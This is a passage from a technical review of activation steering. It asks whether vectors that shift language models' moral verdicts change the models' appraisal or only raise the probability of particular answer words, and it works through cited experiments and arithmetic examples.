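# Steering language models' moral judgments: a changed appraisal or changed answer words

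## Steering vectors, moral verdicts and the two readings

Activation steering changes a language model's output without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to its internal activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". When they added the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because", it wrote a declaration of love.

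Researchers have since built vectors of this kind for moral judgments. When a model is asked about an act, adding the vector can change its answer from "acceptable" to "wrong". The vector may change how the model evaluates the act, or it may make the word "wrong", or the letter that stands for it, more probable after almost any question. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer and what the vector adds to that process.

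### From prompt to verdict

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, and each layer in turn adds to these vectors. The layer's attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation at the same position. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, it holds 1,600 numbers.

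After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, and so obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(t)

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens t. The sum does not depend on a, so it cancels in the difference between two tokens' log probabilities: log P(a) − log P(b) = z(a) − z(b).

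This difference, called the margin, is the usual measure of a model's verdict. Suppose a prompt describes an act, offers "A. unacceptable" and "B. acceptable", and ends in "Answer:". The margin for "unacceptable" is then the log probability of "A" minus that of "B". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean log probability per token, which also works for answers several tokens long.

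Other studies use measures similar to the margin. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) has models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and subtracts the total probability of 14 negative words from that of 14 positive ones ("justified", "right" and so on). Some of its analyses instead use the difference of the logarithms, or the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. It applies the softmax to the logits of those six digits alone and uses the resulting probabilities to compute an average score.

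The model doesn't have to write anything, so the measurement is exact and takes little compute. But it also produces a margin when the model was not about to give a verdict, and that margin doesn't reflect a judgment. Liga and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B put only 2 to 16% of its next-token probability on evaluative words when a phrase ended in a bare "is"; two short priming sentences raised that to between 31 and 63%. Andersen and Dichas had to append the Norwegian word for "Answer:" to their items, because without it one of their models almost always favoured "1", the digit with the lowest ID in its token list.

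### Building the vector and adding it

Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over many:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

For each of N pairs, xᵢ⁺ is the prompt on the target side, xᵢ⁻ is its opposite, and h is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token. In the original method, both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where Panickssery and colleagues record h. Gao and colleagues instead vary the scenario. For example, one pair concerns cooking food on a boat, which is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. Both prompts stop before any answer, and Gao and colleagues record h at the last token, the pre-answer position.

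Adding the vector is simpler still:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. The experimenter also has to choose a layer and one or more positions. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found the largest effects around layer 13; they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Gao and colleagues work at about three quarters of the model's depth, with α = 0.8, and add the vector once, at the pre-answer position. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), Xu and Sun intervene at layer 20 of 32, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generates after it. Their strengths of 1.5 and 3 can't be compared with Gao and colleagues' 0.8, because Xu and Sun first scale each vector to length one. Steering too strongly degrades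 the text, which led Panickssery and colleagues to limit their multipliers.

Such a vector contains whatever differs, on average, between the two sides of the pairs. Xu and Sun warn that a vector controls what its construction contrast varies, which may be more than the concept it is named after. For example, the construction prompts for Gao and colleagues' NormBank vectors always assign A to "taboo", B to "normal" and C to "expected". Averaging over thousands of pairs removes scenario details such as the boat and the chef, but leaves the difference between a scenario that breaks a norm and one that fulfils it. To the extent that the model answers correctly, averaging also leaves the difference between being about to output "A" and being about to output "C", because the two differences occur together in pair after pair.

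Hidden states carry information about both the answer letter and the behaviour it stands for. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations at the answer letter, the points always separated by letter, and from about a third of the way through the layers they also separated by behaviour. The letter part can cancel only if the experimenter varies which letter stands for the behaviour from pair to pair.

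### The two readings

On one reading, steering produces an *appraisal effect*, meaning that the model evaluates the scenario differently. "Appraisal" here means a functional state within the model's hidden states that depends on the scenario and guides many outputs, including the verdict, the reasons for it and the choice of what to do. Using the term doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. If steering has changed that state, the change should appear in any format used to elicit the evaluation.

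The rival reading is an *answer-token effect*, in which steering changes the probability of particular words or option letters, whatever they mean in the current prompt. At the last layer, ignoring a normalisation step, a token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector w in the unembedding matrix. Adding αv there changes the logit of A minus the logit of B by α v·(w(A) − w(B)), which does not depend on the scenario. A vector that points along w(A) − w(B) therefore favours "A" equally after a question about theft and a question about the capital of France. Steering at an earlier layer leaves both readings possible, because the remaining layers process the altered hidden state before the model computes any logits.

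(Liga and colleagues trace moral verdicts and verdicts on manners or prudence to the same attention heads, so the state that moves may be a general evaluation and not a moral one. For the formats below this makes no difference, since a general evaluation would show in all of them too.)

For example, an office worker takes a box of pens home, and the prompt offers "A. unacceptable" and "B. acceptable". Without steering, the margin for "unacceptable" is 0.5. Counting only the two answers, the probability of "unacceptable" is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Steering adds 2.0 to the margin, which raises the probability to 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or 92%.

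Two different vectors could each produce exactly this result. The *appraisal vector* changes the model's evaluation of taking the pens, and later layers turn that evaluation into whichever answer currently expresses it. The *letter vector* only raises the logit of "A" by 2.0 relative to "B". Telling them apart requires changing the format, because both can add 2.0 in every scenario that uses the current one. The standard control, a random vector of the same length, would not separate them either, since both would easily beat it.

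| Format | Appraisal vector | Letter vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters: A = unacceptable, B = acceptable | "Unacceptable" rises from 62% to 92% | "Unacceptable" rises from 62% to 92% |
| Reassigned letters: A = acceptable, B = unacceptable | "Unacceptable" rises to 92%, now through B | "Unacceptable" falls to 18% |
| Reversed question: "Is this wrong?", A = no, B = yes | "Yes" rises to 92% | "Yes" falls to 18% |
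| Free text | Harsher verdicts, with reasons to match | No systematic change in verdict or reasons |
| Choice between taking and leaving the pens | Leaving them gains, whichever letter it has | The action with the letter A gains |

The percentages assume that the unsteered margin for condemning the act is 0.5 in each format and that the model has no bias toward either letter. The 18% comes from a steered margin of 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5.

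Real vectors may well do some of both, and reassigned letters then give a rough way to divide the effect. Let s be the part of the push that follows the meaning and a the part that follows the letter. The original format measures s + a and the reassigned one s − a. If the gain for "unacceptable" is 2.0 originally and 0.4 after the letters change places, then s is 1.2 and a is 0.8. This supposes that the parts simply add up and that the model copes equally well with both assignments, neither of which one can take for granted. (When Gao and colleagues ran such a test, the letter part was the larger on NormBank, while on Social Chemistry 101 the effect mostly followed the meaning.)

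Reassigning the answer letters does not test whether a vector favours particular answer words. Suppose the construction prompts all asked "Is this acceptable?" and condemnation was always "no". A vector built from them might raise the probability of "no" whatever act is being judged. If the question is changed to "Is this wrong?", a model with a changed appraisal should move towards "yes", while a model that is only more likely to say "no" moves towards acquitting the office worker. Reversing the question still does not detect a vector that raises the probability of "wrong" and "unacceptable" themselves, because its effect looks like a changed appraisal wherever those words are the answers.

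Free-text answers help distinguish the two readings, but only to a limited extent. A changed appraisal should alter what the model says about the case, for instance by bringing in the employer's loss and dropping the excuse that everybody does it. A vector that only favours an answer letter should have little effect on ordinary prose. A vector that favours the word "wrong" is harder to rule out, because once the model has written "this is wrong because", it is likely to give a reason against the act whether or not its appraisal has changed. Reasons given before the verdict are therefore better evidence of a changed appraisal than reasons given after it. The scoring also matters. Xu and Sun, who steer models towards particular ethical theories, give a response credit for applying the theory's standard to the situation, but not for merely naming the theory.

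Asking the model to choose between actions avoids evaluative words. The prompt describes the office worker's two options and asks which to take, without mentioning right or wrong. Each action should be labeled A half of the time. Under the letter vector, the margin for leaving the pens is then 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, which averages to 0.5, the same as without steering. (The margins should be averaged rather than the percentages, because 92 and 18 average to 55, which would suggest a small effect where there is none.) Under the appraisal vector, the margin for leaving the pens should rise in both orders. The rise need not be 2.0, because a model's choices may not follow its evaluations at a fixed rate, or at all. A shift in choices is therefore strong evidence for a changed appraisal, but the absence of a shift is only weak evidence against it.

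### The test materials

Most of the experiments draw their cases from a few public collections. NormBank, by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), contains 155,000 social norms, each tied to a situation, so the same behaviour can be expected, okay or unexpected depending on who does it and where. For example, a customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista working there may not. Its annotators described what people expect of one another and did not apply any ethical theory, so a "taboo" verdict on NormBank is not necessarily a moral one.

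Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) compiled *Social Chemistry 101*, a set of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", about 104,000 everyday situations. It includes crowd workers' judgments of how good or bad each action is. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, with more than 130,000 examples on justice, virtue, duties, well-being and commonsense morality. To keep the cases clear-cut, they discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed.

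The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from psychology, measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Andersen and Dichas used the 30-item version. In half of its items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong (for example, "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally", in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*), and in the other half they rate their agreement with moral statements. A revised form, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and six scales, with fairness divided into equality and proportionality.

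## The case that steering changes the appraisal

Suppose an experimenter builds a vector by averaging over one-sentence descriptions of cruelty, with no question or answer options, and adding it changes a model's ratings on a moral questionnaire. The descriptions contain no ratings, so the average can't have captured the model preparing to output "4" or "5". But they do share a moral subject with the questionnaire. On the appraisal reading, the simplest explanation is that the vector carries a moral concept, which the model uses in answering. That single cause would account for the shift in every format where it appears. On the rival reading, the vector has to happen to favour the right answer tokens in each new format too.

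Vectors like the NormBank ones from Gao and colleagues can't support this argument from transfer, because the prompts used to construct them always gave "taboo" the letter A. Their Social Chemistry 101 vectors fit the argument better, since the effect mostly followed the meaning when the letters were swapped. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to 14 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, half base and half instruction-tuned. They conclude that their steering acts on the moral constructs themselves.

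### Five vectors from short scenes

Yu and colleagues begin with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenes from psychology. In one Care scene, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more scenes in the same style until each foundation had about 200, and human experts reviewed them. When 39 participants rated how wrong the behaviour was on a five-point scale, the original scenes averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31.

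The experimenters run the model on each scene and record its hidden state at the last token. For each foundation, they average these states, subtract the average over a comparison set, and scale the result to length one. The comparison set is about 200 "Social Norm" scenes, which concern conventions instead of morals. Subtracting its average makes the vectors "debiased". They should capture whatever distinguishes, for example, cruelty from bad manners, and that includes the subject matter (people getting hurt) as well as any evaluation of it.

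Yu and colleagues tested whether the vectors pick up moral content outside the scenes. They ran Reddit posts that human annotators had already labelled by foundation through two of the models, and measured how far each post's hidden state pointed along each vector. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, posts about all five foundations scored clearly higher than non-moral posts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Care posts scored clearly higher than non-moral posts, but Fairness posts scored only slightly higher, and at some layers they scored lower.

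So the vectors do carry something general about moral subjects, at least in Qwen. The argument also needs the models to use this information when they answer, and here the match is poor. Llama's Fairness vector hardly separates posts about fairness from other posts, yet it moves the Fairness score about four fifths as strongly as the Care vector moves the Care score. In Qwen, the Authority vector separates posts almost as well as the Care vector does, but has the weakest steering effect of the five. If steering worked through the concept that the vector picks out, one would expect the two rankings to agree better. (Separation peaks at different layers from steering, which may explain part of the mismatch.)

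### The search for a layer

Yu and colleagues add the vector once, at the final token of the prompt, and read the answer at that same token. This leaves the hidden states over the questionnaire item unchanged. The vector may still change what attention heads in later layers bring from the item to the final token, which would be one way to change the appraisal. It may also directly affect the scores of the answer digits.

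They set the strength α relative to the model:

α = ρ r̄

Here r̄ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents, and ρ takes seven values from −0.20 to 0.20, so the added vector is at most a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. The experimenters steer at each layer in turn and fit a straight line to the questionnaire score against α. They discard layers where the line slopes downwards or fits badly (R² below 0.90, or p above 0.05), and keep the remaining layer with the steepest slope. At least one layer passes for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

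That figure is less impressive than it looks. Small changes to the input of a smooth function usually change its output almost linearly. And with 28 to 80 layers to choose from, even a vector that affects the digits by accident will often produce a positive slope in at least one of them.

In the base version of Mistral-7B, the search picked the last of the model's 32 layers for at least one moral foundation. A vector added at that layer shifts the logits of the answer digits almost regardless of the item. This is an answer-token effect by construction, but the vector still passes the filter.

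### Steering with features

Yu and colleagues also steer with a finer-grained vector built using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary (here, 64 out of about 131,000). For each foundation, they add up the ten features whose directions are closest to the foundation vector and scale the sum to length one. Across four models and five foundations, this composite had a steeper slope than the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases.

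The gain matters most where the whole vector has little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a whole vector of length two raises the Care score by about 0.48 points on a five-point scale, but the Authority score by only 0.08. Yu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be compliant partly merges authority and loyalty with the Social Norm baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes much of them. If so, the features would recover what the subtraction removed.

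If the features stood for moral concepts, this would be good evidence for a changed appraisal. GPT-5.1 described the web passages that activate each feature most, and five annotators checked the descriptions. Several Care features respond to atrocities and extreme suffering. But the features filed under Authority include one for organisational management and one for assistants and their job titles, and a Fairness feature responds to the quality of scientific studies. These features represent topics rather than moral concepts, and making the topic of suffering more active in a model does not necessarily make it judge any act more harshly.

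### Three questionnaires answered in digits

The main behavioural measure is the MFQ-2, the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Yu and colleagues score it much as Andersen and Dichas score theirs, using only the probabilities of the answer digits (here "1" to "5"), and average the items in each scale. A vector that favours high digits would therefore raise every scale, whatever the items are about. Testing whether the Care vector raises Care and leaves Loyalty unchanged would check for this, but the reported results cover only the foundation that matches the vector. The MFQ-2 scores behind the 68 of 70 result would therefore be expected whether steering changed the model's appraisal or only its answer digits.

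The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21) is a better test. Its 21 items measure the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. Yu and colleagues build a new vector for it by subtracting Authority scenes from Care scenes. Moral psychology predicts that a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. They choose the layer using only the MFQ-2, then apply the same intervention to the PVQ-21, so they can't have tuned it to the PVQ-21 results.

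The scored tokens are again digits, "1" to "6" (one passage of the paper mentions five options). But this time the scoring subtracts the model's average rating over all 21 items, so a push that raises every rating equally cancels out.

Of 84 slopes (six outcomes in each of 14 models), 76% have the predicted sign. The last questionnaire in the table is a single item on political ideology. Each slope is the change in score per unit of ρ, so the largest change within the tested range is a fifth of the slope shown.

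| Model | Universalism (should rise) | Conformity (should fall) | Ideology (should fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | +0.912 | −1.085 | −0.683 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | +0.354 | −1.205 | +0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | +0.014 | −0.070 | +0.189 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | +0.084 | +1.090 | +0.136 |
| Mistral-7B, base | −0.060 | +0.061 | +0.085 |

The 76% overstates the evidence. One of the six outcomes, self-transcendence, is the average of universalism and benevolence, and centring forces some values down whenever others go up. All six signs are correct in eight models and wrong in Mistral's base version, so the data look more like 14 independent observations than 84. Many of the effects with the correct sign are also tiny. For example, universalism in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B rises by 0.003 points at the strongest setting.

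Centring doesn't remove every kind of digit push either. A vector might only favour higher digits, multiplying the odds of each digit against the one below it by 1.35. Before steering, the model divides its probability equally between 3, 4 and 5 on one item, and puts 90% on 4 and 5% on each neighbour on another. Both expected ratings are 4.00. The vector raises the uncertain item's rating to 4.20 and the confident item's to 4.03. If these were the only two items, centring would turn these increases into a rise of 0.08 for the uncertain item and a fall of 0.08 for the confident one, which would look like a trade-off between values.

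A push toward high digits would produce the predicted pattern only if most of the models were less certain about universalism than about tradition, and a push toward low digits only if they were more certain. That is possible, but it requires more coincidence than the explanation that steering changes the appraisal. The PVQ-21 result is the paper's best evidence that the vectors carry more than a preference for certain digits.

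The ideology item runs from "1" (very liberal) to "7" (very conservative), and the scored tokens are those seven digits. A push towards care should lower the answer. With only one item, the scores can't be centred, so any vector that favours low digits would give the predicted result. Even so, only 4 of the 14 models move as predicted. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single item and to training that discourages instruction-tuned models from placing themselves politically. The second explanation fits the four models that don't move, which are all instruction-tuned, but not the six that move the wrong way, since four of those are base models.

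To check for side effects, Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on 11 of the models. At the strengths used for steering, whole vectors lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points, and feature composites lowered it by up to 3.45 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Correct answers on MMLU can be any of the letters A to D, so a strong push towards one letter would probably have lowered accuracy more. The test can't detect a push towards particular digits. Yu and colleagues also did not comprehensively measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity.

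The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B also has a separate problem. It gets 26.45% of MMLU questions right without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its base version gets about 76%. Taking the next token as the answer evidently doesn't capture this model's answers, so its questionnaire results, including the large rise in conformity, should be treated as weak evidence for either side.

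### Earlier experiments on anger, weddings and duty

In 2023, Turner and colleagues argued against another deflationary account of steering, the idea that adding a vector is equivalent to adding a word to the prompt. They point out that a hidden state can contain three times "wedding" minus three times a space, added to the word "I", whereas a prompt can't. They also tested the idea on GPT-2-XL, using the prompt "I think you're" and the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" multiplied by ten.

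The vector produced a stream of abuse when it was recorded just before layer 20 and added back there. The raw embeddings of the two words, which no layer has processed yet, had little or no effect on how angry the text was when added at layer 20. If steering were word injection, they should have produced abuse too. A vector recorded before layer 2 had an intermediate effect, with some continuations insulting the reader and others calling the reader a very nice person. Length doesn't fully explain this difference, because although early vectors are shorter, the layer-2 vector still had a weaker effect than the layer-20 vector after it was lengthened to match. The layers in between evidently add something that matters for anger.

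In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues compared steering with a wedding vector to putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, the vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value, and the added word had a similar effect (0.890). On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged (0.994), while the added word raised it to 1.132.

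These results make it hard to regard steering as equivalent to adding words to the prompt, but they don't rule out a direct effect on the answer tokens. Twenty layers of processing could build a richer representation of anger, or just as easily a readiness to output swear words. The wedding vector mostly raised the probability of wedding-related tokens, which we would expect on either account. When the experimenters added it at the very end of "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which make sense after "wedding" but not after "said". Yu and colleagues also add their vectors at the final token before the answer.

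Sentiment also differs from moral judgment. The anger experiment measured the tone of the text and gave the model no act to evaluate. A model can write angrily without judging theft more severely than before, and it can condemn theft in a calm tone.

*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) was an early attempt to steer moral reasoning itself. Its method, SARA, makes a model's activations more similar to those on one prompt and less similar to those on another, instead of adding a fixed vector. One prompt stated that only moral duties matter, regardless of the consequences, and the other stated the reverse. Tlaie applied SARA to Gemma-2B on a single dilemma, about whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then classified the answers by school of ethics.

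Steering towards duty produced more duty-based reasoning, and steering towards consequences produced more utilitarian reasoning, most clearly at early and late layers. All the example answers recommended reporting the parent. This is compatible with a changed appraisal, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can both favour reporting. But the steering prompts consist largely of the words "duties" and "consequences", and a classifier that identifies ethical schools is likely to rely on such words. A vector that only made those words more frequent might have produced the same classifications.

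## The case that steering raises the probability of answer words

The answer-token reading is that steering changes a model's moral verdict mostly by directly changing the scores of the answer words, whether or not it also changes how the model processes the scenario.

### How a vector favours a word

With h as the final hidden state and w(t) as token t's vector in the unembedding matrix, the steered logit is:

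z′(t) = w(t)·(h + αv) = z(t) + α v·w(t)

The added term does not contain h, so it is the same for every scenario. (Real models rescale the hidden state before this step, so the formula holds only roughly. The rescaling makes the added term larger for some scenarios than for others, but it can't change its sign.)

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The output vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "wrong", (−1, 0, 0) for "acceptable" and (0, 2, 0) for "Paris". The steering vector is (0, 0, 1) and α is 2.

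| Prompt | Hidden state | Logit of "wrong" | Logit of "acceptable" | Logit of "Paris" | Margin of "wrong" over "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a bicycle is | (1, 0, 0) | 1 → 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 → 4 |
| Giving to a food bank is | (−1.5, 0, 0) | −1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 → −1 |
| The capital of France is | (0, 3, 0) | 0 → 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 → 2 |

The margin rises by 2 in every row, although none of the prompts uses the third number. With α = 4, the model would call giving to a food bank wrong. In the last row, the model still answers "Paris" because "wrong" started too far behind. The probability of "wrong" among the three words has risen sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%, but the output alone doesn't show this.

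The vector (1, 0, 0) also adds the same amount to the margin in every row, even though the first number separates theft from charity. This is true of any vector added at the last layer, whatever it represents.

When steering is applied at an earlier layer, its effect can depend on the scenario. Each layer adds to a running sum, so αv is still part of the sum at the end and still contributes roughly αv·w(t) to the logit of token t. But the layers in between also process the altered state, and what they add can depend on the scenario. An appraisal effect has to come about through those layers, though they may only pass on or amplify a preference for certain tokens. For steering at three quarters of the model's depth, Gao and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the effect on the option letters with correlations of 0.83 to 0.96.

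### Why vectors read before the answer contain such a component

Compare the prompts "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They end in the same word, but a model that gets both right is about to continue them differently. If an experimenter averages the difference in final hidden state over many such pairs, the resulting vector satisfies

v·(w(a) − w(b)) = average margin on the target side − average margin on the other side

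where a and b are the two answer words. If the model favours "wrong" by 2 on one side and "acceptable" by 3 on the other, the vector raises the margin for "wrong" by 5 at α = 1, on any prompt. This follows from the averaging alone, and the better the model answers the construction prompts, the larger the component becomes.

The identity holds only at the last layer, but states read just before an answer seem to be unusually effective at earlier layers too. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention method fixed and varied only the text and tokens used to build the vector. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention particular things, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. Vectors read at the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors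 averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what has already appeared in the text.

The states before an answer can carry more than a particular upcoming word, however. In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues used tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, and these states again steered far better than an average that included the answer. The answers varied ("low", "light", "cold" and so on), so no single word can explain the result, and the states must also carry the operation of finding an opposite. In moral contrasts, though, condemnation nearly always ends in "wrong" or one of a few synonyms, so averaging over pairs keeps the word along with whatever evaluation led to it.

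CAA in its original form is a partial exception, because Panickssery and colleagues record the hidden state at the answer letter itself. Braun (2025) points out in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the next token there is probably a closing bracket in both the positive and negative examples. These vectors can still contain the letter, but as a token the model has just read, not one it is about to output.

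### A last-layer vector that mostly writes "To"

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, give an unusually clear example of a vector that acts on a word. They used reinforcement learning on maths problems, rather than contrasting prompts, to train a vector at one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

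Much of this vector's gain in accuracy seems to come from its effect on the answer's opening word rather than from better reasoning. Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix and found that the token it matched best was "To". Its largest effect was on the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the effect was weaker and the favoured word was "Step".

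Vectors at earlier layers worked differently from the one at the last layer. Sinii and colleagues measured how steering at each layer of the Qwen model changed the final hidden state. The changes from all the earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but their similarity to the change from the last layer was only about 0.21. Even the vector one layer before the last produced much of its gain through the final feed-forward block, and it promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution".

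The arithmetic above therefore doesn't fully extend to steering in the middle of a model, which does more than apply a last-layer push early, at least for vectors trained in this way. Vectors built from moral contrasts could differ, because their construction doesn't select for what works at a given layer. The "To" result also shows that a push on one word can have large effects as the model continues writing.

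### Moving "is morally" completions

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered the kind of completion for which the averaging argument predicts a word component. They used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 284 pairs of prompts like the two about lying, generated by paraphrasing a smaller set of contrasts. For each pair, they took the difference between the feed-forward outputs at the last token and added it at the last token of one of the prompts. They then measured the logit margin between permissive words ("right", "acceptable", "justified") and restrictive ones.

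The paper emphasises late layers, but the main experiment steers ten layers, from the first to the last. At the best strength, the margin moved towards the permissive words for 278 of the 284 pairs, but the shifts were small. Liga and Yu counted a shift as a success only if it went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078, and 57 pairs (20%) passed. If two answers start out equally likely, a shift of 0.078 raises the probability of one from 50% to about 52%. Without steering, 253 of the prompts already favoured the permissive words, so steering had few verdicts to overturn.

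A second experiment altered only a few neurons in layers 28 and 31 (the layers are numbered 0 to 31). With one neuron per layer, 89% of pairs "flipped", and with five or ten, all of them did. Reversing the sign of the intervention reversed the effect almost as reliably. These results could have explanations other than a compact mechanism for moral stance. The threshold for a flip was half as high as before, so a pair could count as flipped without a change in the preferred word. By the published formulas, the ten-neuron change is also ten times as long, relative to the spread of the activations, as the vector added at each layer in the main experiment.

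Liga and Yu also chose the signs by trial. If a small push moved the margin the wrong way, they reversed the push. With signs chosen this way, a small enough push in almost any direction will raise the margin, and the opposite push will lower it. Success in both directions is therefore weak evidence that the chosen neurons have anything to do with morality. A comparison with random directions would have helped, and Liga and Yu list it among their next steps.

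The experiments included neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and steering left the generated text identical in all 852 comparisons. This rules out a vector that damages the model's output in general or inserts moral words everywhere, but it doesn't rule out an answer-token effect, because the output in the France row of the table above was also unchanged. On a neutral prompt, the most likely word usually has a much higher logit than "acceptable", so a shift of a tenth of a logit won't change which word is most likely.

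The threshold is more informative. Liga and Yu set it so that 95% of the margin shifts on neutral prompts fell below it. Steering therefore also moved the balance between "acceptable" and "wrong" on prompts that described no act, and for 80% of the moral pairs the shift in the expected direction did not exceed the threshold. The other 20% did exceed it, compared with only 5% of the neutral trials, a difference we would not expect if steering had the same effect whatever the prompt. Some of this difference probably comes from tuning, since Liga and Yu picked the best strength on the same 284 pairs and calibrated the threshold at lower strengths. The effect may still depend partly on the scenario, but the experiment can't show that this dependence is a changed appraisal.

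### Can balancing the letters remove the problem?

Defenders of steering vectors can reply that the letter should cancel out of the average if the target behaviour is option A in half of the construction pairs and option B in the other half. Gao and colleagues built a vector on this principle as a control, averaging over all six ways of assigning three letters to three verdicts.

The cancellation is exact under two conditions. There must be equally many pairs of each kind, and the letter must contribute the same amount to the hidden state whichever behaviour it stands for. Call its contribution ℓ(A) in the pairs where A is the target and ℓ(B) in those where B is. With equal numbers, the average retains

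½ [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

which is zero only if the two contributions are equal. Unequal numbers are a minor worry. With 130 pairs of one kind and 120 of the other, 4% of the letter difference survives. The second condition is harder to guarantee, because a model may represent "A" differently when it stands for an answer that the model would rather avoid.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried balancing on a large scale. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, most of them about a model's professed traits and opinions, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They balanced A against B, and also "Yes" against "No" in datasets that used those answers. For each question they steered the model at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the margin for the target answer rose as strength increased, a slope they call steerability.

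Steering still generally worked better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The letters showed no such overall trend, but within individual datasets, steering worked much better towards one letter than the other. For example, it worked better towards B on a dataset about whether the model would accept a neutral change to its goals, and towards A on one about self-awareness. The letter and the answer word together explained a large share of the variation in steerability between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

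This differs from the better-known tendency of *unsteered* models to prefer a certain letter or position whatever it stands for. That preference is present with and without steering, so it cancels when one subtracts the two logit margins, but not when one subtracts probabilities. Suppose a model favours A over B by 3 logits and steering adds 2 to the target's margin. If the target is A, its probability rises from 95% to 99%, and if the target is B, from 5% to 27%. The same change in logits looks about five times as large for B. Tan and colleagues used logits, so the model's initial preferences do not explain their result, and correcting for them would not remove it.

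The result does not necessarily mean that the balanced vectors still encode answer letters. Later layers might convert a changed attitude into "Yes" more readily than into "No", in which case even a vector free of answer words would have unequal effects. But unequal conversion alone should only change the size of the effect, whereas a leftover preference for a token can reverse it. Suppose the part of the push that follows the meaning is 0.5 and the part that favours B is 0.8. Steering then pushes towards the target answer by 1.3 when that answer is B and by −0.3 when it is A, so the half of the questions with target A move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which almost half of the questions moved the wrong way, and in some datasets the questions formed two clusters, one of them with negative steerability. This pattern fits a leftover token preference well, although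 other features of the questions could also produce it.

### Unreliable vectors and scattered differences

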